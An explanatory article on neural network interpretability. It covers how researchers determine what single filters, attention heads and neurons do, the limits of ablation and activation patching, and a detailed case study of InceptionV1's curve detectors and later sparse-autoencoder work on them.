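# What single filters, attention heads and neurons do in a neural network: curve detectors, induction heads, knowledge neurons and joint estimates of contribution

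## Components, roles and contributions

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Given an image or a piece of text, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a score, or logit, for each possible answer, such as a label for the image or the next word of the text. No programmer writes the intermediate steps, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network arrives at its answers has to reconstruct them. The field that attempts this is called interpretability.

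Some interpretability research studies components, which are parts of a network small enough to examine individually. Most of this work takes one component at a time and tries to describe what it does, such as detecting curves or copying an earlier word. A newer approach estimates how much every component adds to a particular prediction, without describing what each one does. Both approaches study the same few kinds of component and use the same few experiments.

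### Filters, attention heads and neurons

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The results from all positions form a new grid, the filter's channel, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes a picture 224 pixels square and applies 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. After a step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, the result is 96 channels of 55 by 55 numbers. Filters in later layers take those channels as input instead of pixels, and each filter has one small grid of weights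 for every input channel. Vision researchers often call a whole channel a "neuron" or "unit".

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token, and each layer reads from it and adds an output to it. Because layers can only add to the stream, they can cancel an earlier output only by adding its negative.

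Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, and writes a mixture of what it reads there. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the head adds

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head reads, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. An MLP neuron, by contrast, works within a single position. It is one hidden unit of the feed-forward (MLP) layer that usually follows the attention heads. The neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with a fixed reading vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ that suppresses most negative values, and adds a fixed writing vector scaled by the outcome: $\sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\, w_{\text{out}}$.

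*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example with one attention head and one neuron, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The head, in the first layer, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two and raises the logit of "Prize". Real models are messier, but heads and neurons usually divide the work this way.

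### Response, computation and contribution

A researcher who calls something a "wheel neuron" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the neuron's activation is high when a picture contains a wheel, which the researcher can check by showing the network pictures. The second is about what the neuron computes from its inputs. It might combine curves arranged around a hub, or it might detect the grey asphalt that tends to appear under wheels. Ordinary photographs of cars will hardly distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can tell them apart by examining the weights or by using pictures that separate wheels from roads. The third is that the network's classification of a picture as "car" depends on the neuron, which researchers can establish only by altering the neuron and observing the effect on the classification.

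A component's *role* describes what it responds to or computes. Its *contribution* is how much a stated output of the model depends on it, measured by intervening on the component. A component can have a clear role but no net contribution. Suppose a neuron fires for every wheel and nothing else. It lowers the "car" score by 2 directly, but it also excites a second neuron, which raises the score by 2. Switching off the wheel neuron removes both effects, so the score doesn't change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes a toy network with this kind of cancellation, in which an active neuron has no net contribution. Duplication produces the same outcome, because if either of two neurons is enough to trigger the answer, switching off only one changes nothing.

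A high activation also does not show whether a unit raises or lowers an output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) points out that a very active unit may be suppressing an output.

The gap shows up in trained networks too. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded what changed. The strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured the gap across whole networks. They gave each unit a selectivity score,

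$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all the others. A unit that fires for one class only scores 1. They then switched units off one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to nothing, and in networks for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units there tended to matter less.

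*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply published within months, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that a unit's selectivity predicts fairly well how much accuracy on a specific class will fall. The findings are compatible because a unit that matters a great deal for one class in a thousand will hardly affect the average.

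Some components can't be described by a single feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, report a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Pictures optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side, so it is not responding to some subtle feature that these share. Olah and colleagues call such neurons *polysemantic*. Labelling this one a "cat-face detector" would be true but misleading, because the label omits its response to cars.

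### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers measure a component's contribution by ablating it, which means overriding its weights or its output, and comparing the model's output before and after. The change when only one component is ablated is that component's *leave-one-out effect*. Experiments that override a component's output commonly use one of several replacement values.

| Intervention | What replaces the component's output | What the replacement destroys |
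|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Everything the output carried |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of inputs | Whatever varies across the set |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, drawn at random from the set | Whatever varies, with another input's information put in its place |
| Activation patching | Its value on another input, chosen for comparison | Whatever differs between the two inputs |

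The set of inputs affects what mean and resample ablation test. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, these methods leave intact any information that is constant across the set. If every prompt is an English sentence about a landmark, a head's average output still carries the information that the text is in English and about a landmark, so ablation tests only what the head adds about the particular landmark.

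Activation patching extends that idea by replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt, though some authors use the name for all four interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the question of where a model looks up the location of the Colosseum. The researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead identify components that deal with the language.

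The direction of the swap changes what an experiment can show. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, replacing the output of either the head or the neuron with its value on random words breaks the answer, so both are necessary. The reverse experiment starts from random words and restores one component at a time to its value on "Nobel Peace". Restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does nothing because the word "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

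### Why ablation is not removal

Ablating a component changes its output but leaves the rest of the network as it was. Later layers still read from the place where the component writes, using weights that training fitted to the values that normally occur there. In a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024, *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*) point out that the intervention shifts activations away from their usual distribution, and that the experimenter measures the response to that shift.

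Some of the damage measured by ablation can come from the replacement value itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, in which the model loses information it needed, from spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers false or incoherent information. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that mention two people and leave the recipient's name to fill in. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. The best constant gives the model no more information about the input than zero does, so by their reasoning all the extra loss under zero ablation,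 which is most of the loss for the typical component, comes from spoofing. Mean ablation is not always less damaging than zero ablation, since in the image networks of Morcos and colleagues, fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero.

Patching in natural values can still create combinations of activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$. If the first coordinate comes from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, both measured from the disc's centre, the patched point is $(r, r)$. It lies at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. Grant, Han and colleagues call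 it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, because the experiment may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured how often successful interventions depended on later neurons working outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the share was at most 0.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a larger and newer model, about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspect, but only when the search procedure was barred from the directions that carry the genuine signal. The test is much less reliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal, as in the disc example.

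### From single filters to whole networks

Researchers were studying what single units do before transformers existed. Zeiler and Fergus built a method that runs a convolutional network backwards, from one chosen activation to the pixels that caused it. They saw corners in the second layer, textures in the third, and whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in the fifth. They also used the pictures to find faults in the first two layers of the leading classifier of the day, and improved its accuracy by making the filters smaller and more closely spaced.

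Olah and colleagues proposed a research programme in the essay that opened the "Circuits" series in the online journal *Distill*. They wanted to study networks neuron by neuron and weight by weight, as early microscopists studied cells. The essay made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks consist of understandable features, weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits recur in different networks. Curve detectors were their main example. The next year, Elhage and colleagues applied the programme to language models, starting with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP neurons, and found the heads now known as induction heads. They acknowledged "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far".

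Shah and colleagues asked how all the components of a model act together on a single prediction. Knowing the roles of some components is not enough to predict the output when a few thousand change at once, and a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 22,720 filters. They used regression to fit a *component attribution*, which gives every component a score, so that adding up the scores of the components left in place predicts the output after any set of others has been ablated. They present this as a complement to the study of single components. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) later used the term more broadly in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, applying it to any method that scores components, including those that ablate one at a time. A paper that reports "component attributions" may therefore not have tested any joint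 effect.

### What to ask of a claim about a component

A claim about what a component does, or what it matters for, is incomplete unless it specifies the unit, the inputs, the output, the intervention and the control used for comparison.

A coding error can make an ablation remove the wrong unit. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was supposed to zero one attention head of GPT-2 small. The program instead zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all its heads together. On a simple copying task, its measured effects correlated at only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads.

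A patching result covers only the differences between the chosen prompts. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for the same phrase about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two politicians. It misses components that register "the answer is a country", because they behave identically on both prompts.

An effect can appear or disappear depending on which output is measured. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, although the probability it gave to the right answer could still fall. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a set of 24 components in a small language model whose effect on a decision was 2.85 times that of random components matched for layer and kind. When the effect was measured on a score summed over the whole response, the ratio fell to 1.28. A study also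 needs to state its intervention, because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption method or the metric could lead to different interpretations.

Ablation experiments need controls because almost any damage to a network does some harm. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the heads of a transformer trained on gene activity by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Ablating 20 random heads hurt the model's predictions about gene perturbations more than ablating the top-ranked heads. Huang tested the five top copying heads on examples not used to select them. Ablating one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly drawn heads and 0.051 for other heads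 from the same layers. However, the heads' extra importance for copying compared with arithmetic was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang therefore claims that intervening on these heads has an effect, but does not claim to have shown a contribution specific to copying or a mechanism.

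## Establishing what one filter detects: curve detectors

Ten filters in one layer of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different angle. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI expected to understand them in about a week but spent months. Their 2020 study is worth following step by step because it ran many different tests on the same few filters, and later researchers have checked its conclusions.

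InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog. Nothing in that training rewards a filter for detecting curves. The ten curve detectors are filters in layer 3b, the last of the five layers in the network's "early vision", and respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team called each filter a neuron.

Researchers broadly agree that the first layer of a vision network contains edge detectors, but they disagree about whether later layers contain detectors for ears, cars or faces. Cammarata's team chose curves because they lie between these two cases, are easy to draw to order, and are detected in layer 3b, which is close enough to the pixels for a researcher to trace every connection back to the image. However, success with such a natural feature might not carry over to features that nobody would think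 of looking for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the "Circuits" series, addresses this concern by describing fifteen neurons in the preceding layer, 3a, that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and coarse detail on the other. The researchers had not expected to find such neurons.

### Four claims about ten neurons

Calling a unit a curve detector can mean several things. Cammarata's team separated four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

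| Claim | What it asserts | Experiments that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves themselves excite the neuron, rather than something that tends to accompany curves | Feature visualisation; tracing the neuron's inputs on photographs |
| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs at every level of activation; drawn angles |
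| Family | Together the neurons cover every orientation | Rotated photographs; drawn curves at every angle |

All four concern the neurons' role, and "causality" here means only the step from the picture to the neuron.

### Images optimised to excite the neuron

Feature visualisation searches for the image that excites a neuron most. The search usually starts from noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same project, Olah uses neuron 4b:409 to show what this adds to a collection of photographs. The photographs that excite the neuron show dog heads, but the same photographs would excite a neuron that responded to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimised image contains a snout,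 eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head, which suggests that the neuron responds to the whole head.

The search produces curves for the neurons in 3b. Because it adds only what raises a neuron's activation, the team took this as evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire.

A single search could miss a second favourite stimulus, because it climbs towards whichever peak is within reach. The team therefore also optimised several pictures together with a diversity term, which penalises pictures for resembling each other. In outline, the search maximises

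$$\sum_k a(x_k) - \lambda \sum_{k<l} s(x_k, x_l),$$

where $a(x_k)$ is the neuron's activation on picture $x_k$, $s$ measures how similar two pictures are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a polysemantic neuron, such a term can bring out the unrelated favourites. The curve neurons still produced nothing but curves. This is good evidence against a second stimulus that excites them about as strongly. It is weak evidence against a lesser one, because the search finds only extremes, and researchers have also questioned how well optimised images describe a unit's behaviour on ordinary photographs.

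The pictures also contain details that the word "curve" doesn't describe. The two sides of the curve have bright, opposite hues because the detector responds more strongly when the colour changes across the boundary. Small lines also stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this "combing" and found it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on photographs of places. They suggested several explanations without favouring any. The lines might be there because real curves often have perpendicular marks, such as wheel spokes or the minute marks on a clock. They might also help detect fur, increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, or be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector.

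### Photographs at every level of activation

The team used ImageNet to study how a neuron behaves on natural images. Because some of the work was manual, they did this for only one neuron, 3b:379, which is number 379 in layer 3b. Before negative values are replaced with zero, this neuron's value averages about −200 across the dataset. The neuron fires, meaning its value is positive, in about 11% of cases, and among these, strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones.

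Looking only at the photographs that activate a neuron most can be misleading, so the team sampled images at random from the whole range of activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimised image. Weak positive activations came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or at the wrong angle. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off the neuron's own angle. The most negative activations came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from that angle. One would expect this gradual decline from a curve detector. If the neuron had an unrelated second function, a different kind of image would probably appear somewhere along the scale.

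Many of the photographs at the top were of clocks. Since a neuron's activation on a patch of image is a single number, it can't indicate which part of the patch was responsible. To find out, the team used the fact that a neuron's value before the cut-off is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations,

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i a_i,$$

so that input $i$ accounts for $w_i a_i$ of it. They took the absolute size of each of these products and generated an image to match the combination, using feature visualisation again. The result is a drawing of whatever in the photograph excited or inhibited 3b:379. The drawings showed curves, which counts against the idea that the neuron responds to clocks as such.

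Cammarata then labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide. Images went into one of four groups:

- curves at about the neuron's angle that cross most of the picture
- imperfect curves with at least one significant defect
- unrelated images, containing no curve
- opposing curves, more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's angle

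Activation separated the labels cleanly, with curves at the top and opposing curves at the bottom. But many images that activated the neuron were labelled neither "curve" nor "imperfect curve". When the team drew the inputs responsible, they found that many of these images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Labelling hundreds of curves had given him afterimages, and he could no longer tell a subtle curve from an illusion. The team suggested that in these cases the neuron detected curves better than a person.

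The drawings are not enough to support that suggestion. The main inputs to 3b:379 are simpler curve detectors from the layer before, and the drawings are images optimised to excite those inputs. The drawings would therefore tend to look like curves whenever those inputs were active, whether or not an independent observer would recognise a curve in the photograph. Having a second person label the same images, or measuring the geometry of the contours in them, would have been a stronger check.

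### Why 55% can look like success or failure

The labelled sample contains equal numbers of images from each activation band, but on most images in the dataset the neuron barely fires or doesn't fire at all. When the team weighted their labels by how often each level of activation occurs, the strong responses became too rare to see on the chart. Most images labelled as curves also fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, so 3b:379 hardly looks like a curve detector when the data are weighted this way.

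The team proposed another weighting, by contribution to the neuron's expected value. "Contribution" here refers to the neuron's own average activation, and has nothing to do with the network's output. If $p(a)$ is the density of activation $a$ over the dataset, the average activation is $\int a\,p(a)\,da$, and each level adds $a\,p(a)$ to it. A level at which the neuron is silent adds nothing, however common it is. If $q(a)$ is the fraction of images at level $a$ that show curves or imperfect curves, their share of the average is

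$$\frac{\int a\,p(a)\,q(a)\,da}{\int a\,p(a)\,da}.$$

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two weightings can differ. Suppose a neuron fires in 11% of cases and its positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $\tau$. Activations above $3\tau$ then make up $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the cases in which it fires, and about 0.5% of all cases. They contribute $(1+3)e^{-3}$, or 20%, of the neuron's average activation, and so of the signal it sends to later layers, but a chart of probability density would barely show them.

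Weighting by expected value better reflects the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, because later layers multiply its activation by a weight, so an activation of zero has no effect on them. The measure may still understate the importance of strong responses, because some later steps keep only the largest value in a neighbourhood and discard weaker activations near it. The team called the measure conservative for this reason.

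Images that Cammarata labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves still account for 45% of the average activation. The team attributed this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire, and both explanations are plausible. Labelling errors could also explain why so many images labelled as curves produce weak activations. If strong responses make up 0.5% of cases and a labeller wrongly marks 2% of the remaining images as curves, the mistakes outnumber the strong responses by about four to one. The team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's errors, because such mistakes would have dominated it. The photographs therefore show that when 3b:379 fires strongly, there is almost always a curve at the right angle, but they don't establish that the neuron responds only to such curves. It is less certain what causes the weaker activations,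 and the evidence on that point comes from one neuron and one labeller.

### Rotated photographs, drawn curves and angles

To compare all ten neurons in the family, the team took photographs that excite one of them, rotated the photographs in small steps and recorded every neuron's activation at each step. The resulting graph is a joint tuning curve, adapted from experiments on animal vision. Each neuron's activation roughly follows a bell curve around its own angle, and as one neuron's activation falls, the next one's rises. This would be hard to explain if the ten neurons responded to ten different objects that happened to contain curves, since rotating a clock's rim past one neuron's angle would then not be expected to excite the next.

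Photographs are not labelled with the radius or angle of the curves in them, and good examples are rare, so the team wrote a program to draw curves with any chosen orientation and curvature. Simple line drawings raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. The drawings that did so matched the optimised images in orientation and curvature. The main evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general is that they responded to a wide range of radii, and that filling or colouring the shapes made little difference.

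A curve neuron's activations form a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature. The neuron responds to nearly straight lines only in a narrow range of orientations, but to tightly bent lines in a much wider range, because a tight arc contains many directions. A full circle contains every direction, so some part of it will match any curve neuron.

Thin streaks run through the triangle. Along them, a change in orientation or curvature that a person can barely perceive moves the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata's team called the neurons fragile and found the same problem in other families, including edge detectors in the network's second layer. Their drawings varied in only two ways, but an image can vary in as many ways as it has pixels, so they expected that a search through all of them could find worse failures. The neurons therefore respond to curves in general,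 but may respond much more weakly to a particular curve than to very similar ones.

A further experiment tested whether the neurons respond specifically to curves or to any shape with an edge at the right orientation, since they respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius. The team drew angles made of two straight lines and varied their orientation and sharpness. The activations formed two bands, one for each side of the angle as it lined up with the neuron's curve. They were highest where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, turning the angle into an arc. At each stage the strongest activation rose, and the gap between the two bands filled in. A detector for edges alone would not be expected to respond more strongly to the rounder shapes. The experiment also shows that the neurons' selectivity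 for curves is a matter of degree, since an angle that resembles the curve partially activates them.

The label becomes less certain in the next layer, 4a. One neuron there, 4a:406, appears to respond to curves that face upwards, with a confusing extra response at two other angles. Drawn curves alone would have supported the wrong label, but photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle explained the extra response. The team preferred to call the neuron a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that this was a judgement.

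### Reading the algorithm in the weights

Stimulus experiments show what excites a neuron but not how it computes its response, so the team examined its connections. The first layer contains Gabor filters, which respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle. The third convolutional layer combines these into detectors for lines and tiny curves, and layer 3a contains larger curve detectors that already resemble those in 3b. Unlike those in 3b, the curve detectors in 3a also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred angle, a defect the team called an echo.

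The connection from an early curve detector in 3a to one in 3b is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues report that when the two neurons have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around them. At each point on the arc, the early detector responds to a short stretch of curve running along it. The later neuron adds up these responses, so it receives the most input when the stretches line up into one long curve. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the total. This would explain how 3b gets rid of the echoes.

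Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show this for four curve detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. Each gets positive input from the early detector at its own angle and negative input from the one opposite. From one neuron to the next, the whole pattern of weights rotates by the same amount as the curve. The article's name for this relation is equivariance. If $f(x)$ lists the activations of the ten curve neurons at one position in image $x$, and $g$ is a rotation, then

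$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x),$$

where $g$ on the left rotates the image and on the right moves each activation along to the neuron at the next angle. For ten evenly spaced copies the smallest such rotation would be 36 degrees. The relation greatly reduces the work of understanding the layer, because an explanation of one neuron carries over to the other nine. In the real network it is only approximate. The authors picked the four neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, and warn that some families have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing.

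The same article reports a test that could have proved the researchers wrong. They trained a different network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies. If human observers had merely read rotated families into the original network, there would be little reason for a network with rotation built in to contain the same ones. The new network did develop curve detectors, along with detectors for object boundaries and parted fur. Its accuracy on photographs was very poor because nobody had tuned it, so the result is little evidence of how useful such features are.

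In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand, using what they had learned from InceptionV1's weights to set the weights of a new network without training it. In his talk, Olah describes the method as a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. The finished circuit has around 50,000 parameters. It follows the same order as InceptionV1, combining edge filters into rudimentary lines, these into lines and early curves, and these into full curves. At every stage, a neuron has positive weights to simpler shapes that run along its own. Rotation again kept the task manageable, because the program could reuse one pattern for every angle.

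When the researchers showed both networks drawn curves of various radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons responded in approximately the same way as the originals. This is a demanding test, because a plausible explanation of some weights may not produce a working detector. The result shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to produce the neurons' tuning for angle and curvature.

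Unlike InceptionV1, the hand-built network did not cope with changes in colour and texture. The claim that curve detectors are general includes tolerance of such changes, so some of what makes the original neurons general must lie in connections that the hand-built version leaves out. Olah and colleagues had already noted that the original detectors have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. They also noted that the weight diagrams are simplified. InceptionV1 computes these connections in two steps with a cut-off at zero in between, but the five-by-five grids show the product of the two sets of weights and ignore the cut-off.

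Olah and colleagues also traced where the curve neurons send their output. The next layer combines these outputs into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, with weights arranged as one would expect. This shows that later neurons use the curve detectors, but not how much InceptionV1's answers depend on them. Olah's talk mentions that when the researchers removed another unit, a detector for heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

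Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the neurons systematically or checked that the weights had the same structure in each network.

### Gaps in the family

The joint tuning curves overlap, but they do not cover the full circle evenly. Cammarata's team found two large gaps between the preferred angles of the ten neurons, and some smaller ones on the opposite side. They noted that "double curve" detectors in the same layer, which respond to curves at two quite different angles, help to fill the gaps. These neurons support the claim that the layer responds to curves at every angle, but they are not rotated copies of the single-curve detectors, and their activation doesn't indicate which of the two curves is present.

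Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing angles in combinations of neurons. A layer can represent a feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, even if no single neuron responds to it. Packing more features into a layer than it has neurons is called superposition. To find such directions Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate each activation vector $x$ as

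$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are learned directions and only a few of the amounts $f_i(x)$ are above zero for any one input. For layer 3b the autoencoder had eight times as many directions as there were neurons. It trained on a total of five billion activation vectors, sampled from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, with positions of high activation over-represented.

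Gorton then tested the new features as Cammarata's team had tested the neurons, using drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the angles where no neuron did.

The autoencoder also split the double curve neuron 3b:359, mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and another double curve detector. This third feature may have appeared because the network treats the two curves as one feature, or because the autoencoder failed to separate them. Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single curve features grew. This trend favours the second explanation but does not establish it, because a heavier penalty also changes which features the autoencoder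 separates.

Gorton called the work a very early report and gave examples rather than a systematic survey. InceptionV1 divides layer 3b into parallel branches with different filter sizes, and Gorton trained the autoencoder on only the five-by-five branch, where the curve neurons are concentrated. Later experiments on the entire layer showed that features are spread across branches more than Gorton had assumed. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the five-by-five branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the ones Gorton reported remain valid, but a search of one branch can miss others. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) followed features from layer to layer and found signs of circuits linking the five-by-five branches of successive layers, in an example that ends in detectors for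 white fluffy dogs and dog legs.

Anyone who repeats these experiments should also check that their copy of the network matches the original. Gorton found that Lucent, a feature visualisation library, had slightly changed one of InceptionV1's normalisation steps when converting the model to another programming framework. This changed the model's behaviour significantly, and Gorton had to correct it before comparing the results with the original study.

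The new features support the family claim that layer 3b represents curves at all angles in a regular way, since the missing members turned up where the pattern predicted. They also show that the ten neurons were an incomplete list. A researcher who examined only individual neurons in the layer would have concluded that the network has blind spots at certain angles, when in fact combinations of neurons carried the information.

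People had also sorted the neurons into families by eye. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated that step. The method rotates an image to sixteen angles and mirrors each one, which gives 32 versions. A variant of the sparse autoencoder then learns features that predict layer 3b's activations on all 32 versions from its activations on the original alone. Two features count as similar if some rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Grouping features this way produced clusters that largely matched the families people had proposed, and separated them more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did. It also distinguished curves from lines, because a line feature matches itself after half a turn and a curve feature only after a full turn. Some boundaries remained soft, with one cluster running continuously from sharp corners to rounded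 dents. Because the method has rotation and reflection built in, it can confirm families based on those symmetries but can't show that they are the only sensible way to sort the layer.

### Many curve features or one

Filling the gaps raises the question of how many curve features there are, because orientation varies continuously and a method that divides it into separate detectors could in principle keep dividing it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined this with artificial data in which the only feature was a position on a circle. A sparse autoencoder could slightly reduce its training loss by "tiling" the circle, or covering it with more features that each respond to a shorter arc. The number of features an autoencoder finds may therefore depend on its size and training as well as on the network under study. *Do Sparse Autoencoders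 Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same pattern outside vision, where autoencoder features for years and for days of the week each cover a limited region of a continuous structure, and compared these features to the tuning curves of neurons in the brain.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, applied this idea to the curve detectors. Its method, a block-sparse featurizer, replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. Each block is either on or off, and when it is on, the activation can lie anywhere in the space its directions span. One block can therefore represent a continuous range of values, such as all the orientations of a curve. Trained on InceptionV1, the method produced a single block that responded to curves at every angle, whereas each neuron or autoencoder feature had covered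 only a narrow range.

They then drew curves at every orientation $\theta$ and recorded the block's output $m(\theta)$. Since a full turn brings the curve back to where it started, the output traces a closed loop, which can be written as a sum of waves:

$$m(\theta) = m_0 + \sum_{\omega \geq 1} \left(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right).$$

Here $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed vectors, and wave $\omega$ repeats $\omega$ times in a full turn. The researchers gave the block sixteen dimensions, many more than are needed to represent a circle. The first wave, which has a different value for every direction, accounted for 59% of the variance. The second, which has the same value for a curve and its 180-degree rotation, accounted for 18%, and the third for 12%. The remaining 11% was spread over higher waves.

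This gives a different explanation of why there are ten neurons with ten bumps. To the extent that the block captures the layer's response to curves, each neuron's tuning curve is one coordinate of $m(\theta)$, and so a sum of these waves. A single cosine is positive for 90 degrees on either side of its peak, which would make a very broad detector. With equal amounts of the second and third waves added, the sum $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$ falls to zero 45 degrees from its peak. Mixtures with different peaks give detectors for different angles, all from the same loop. Fel and colleagues also use the second wave to explain why some families of neurons in the network repeat after half a turn.

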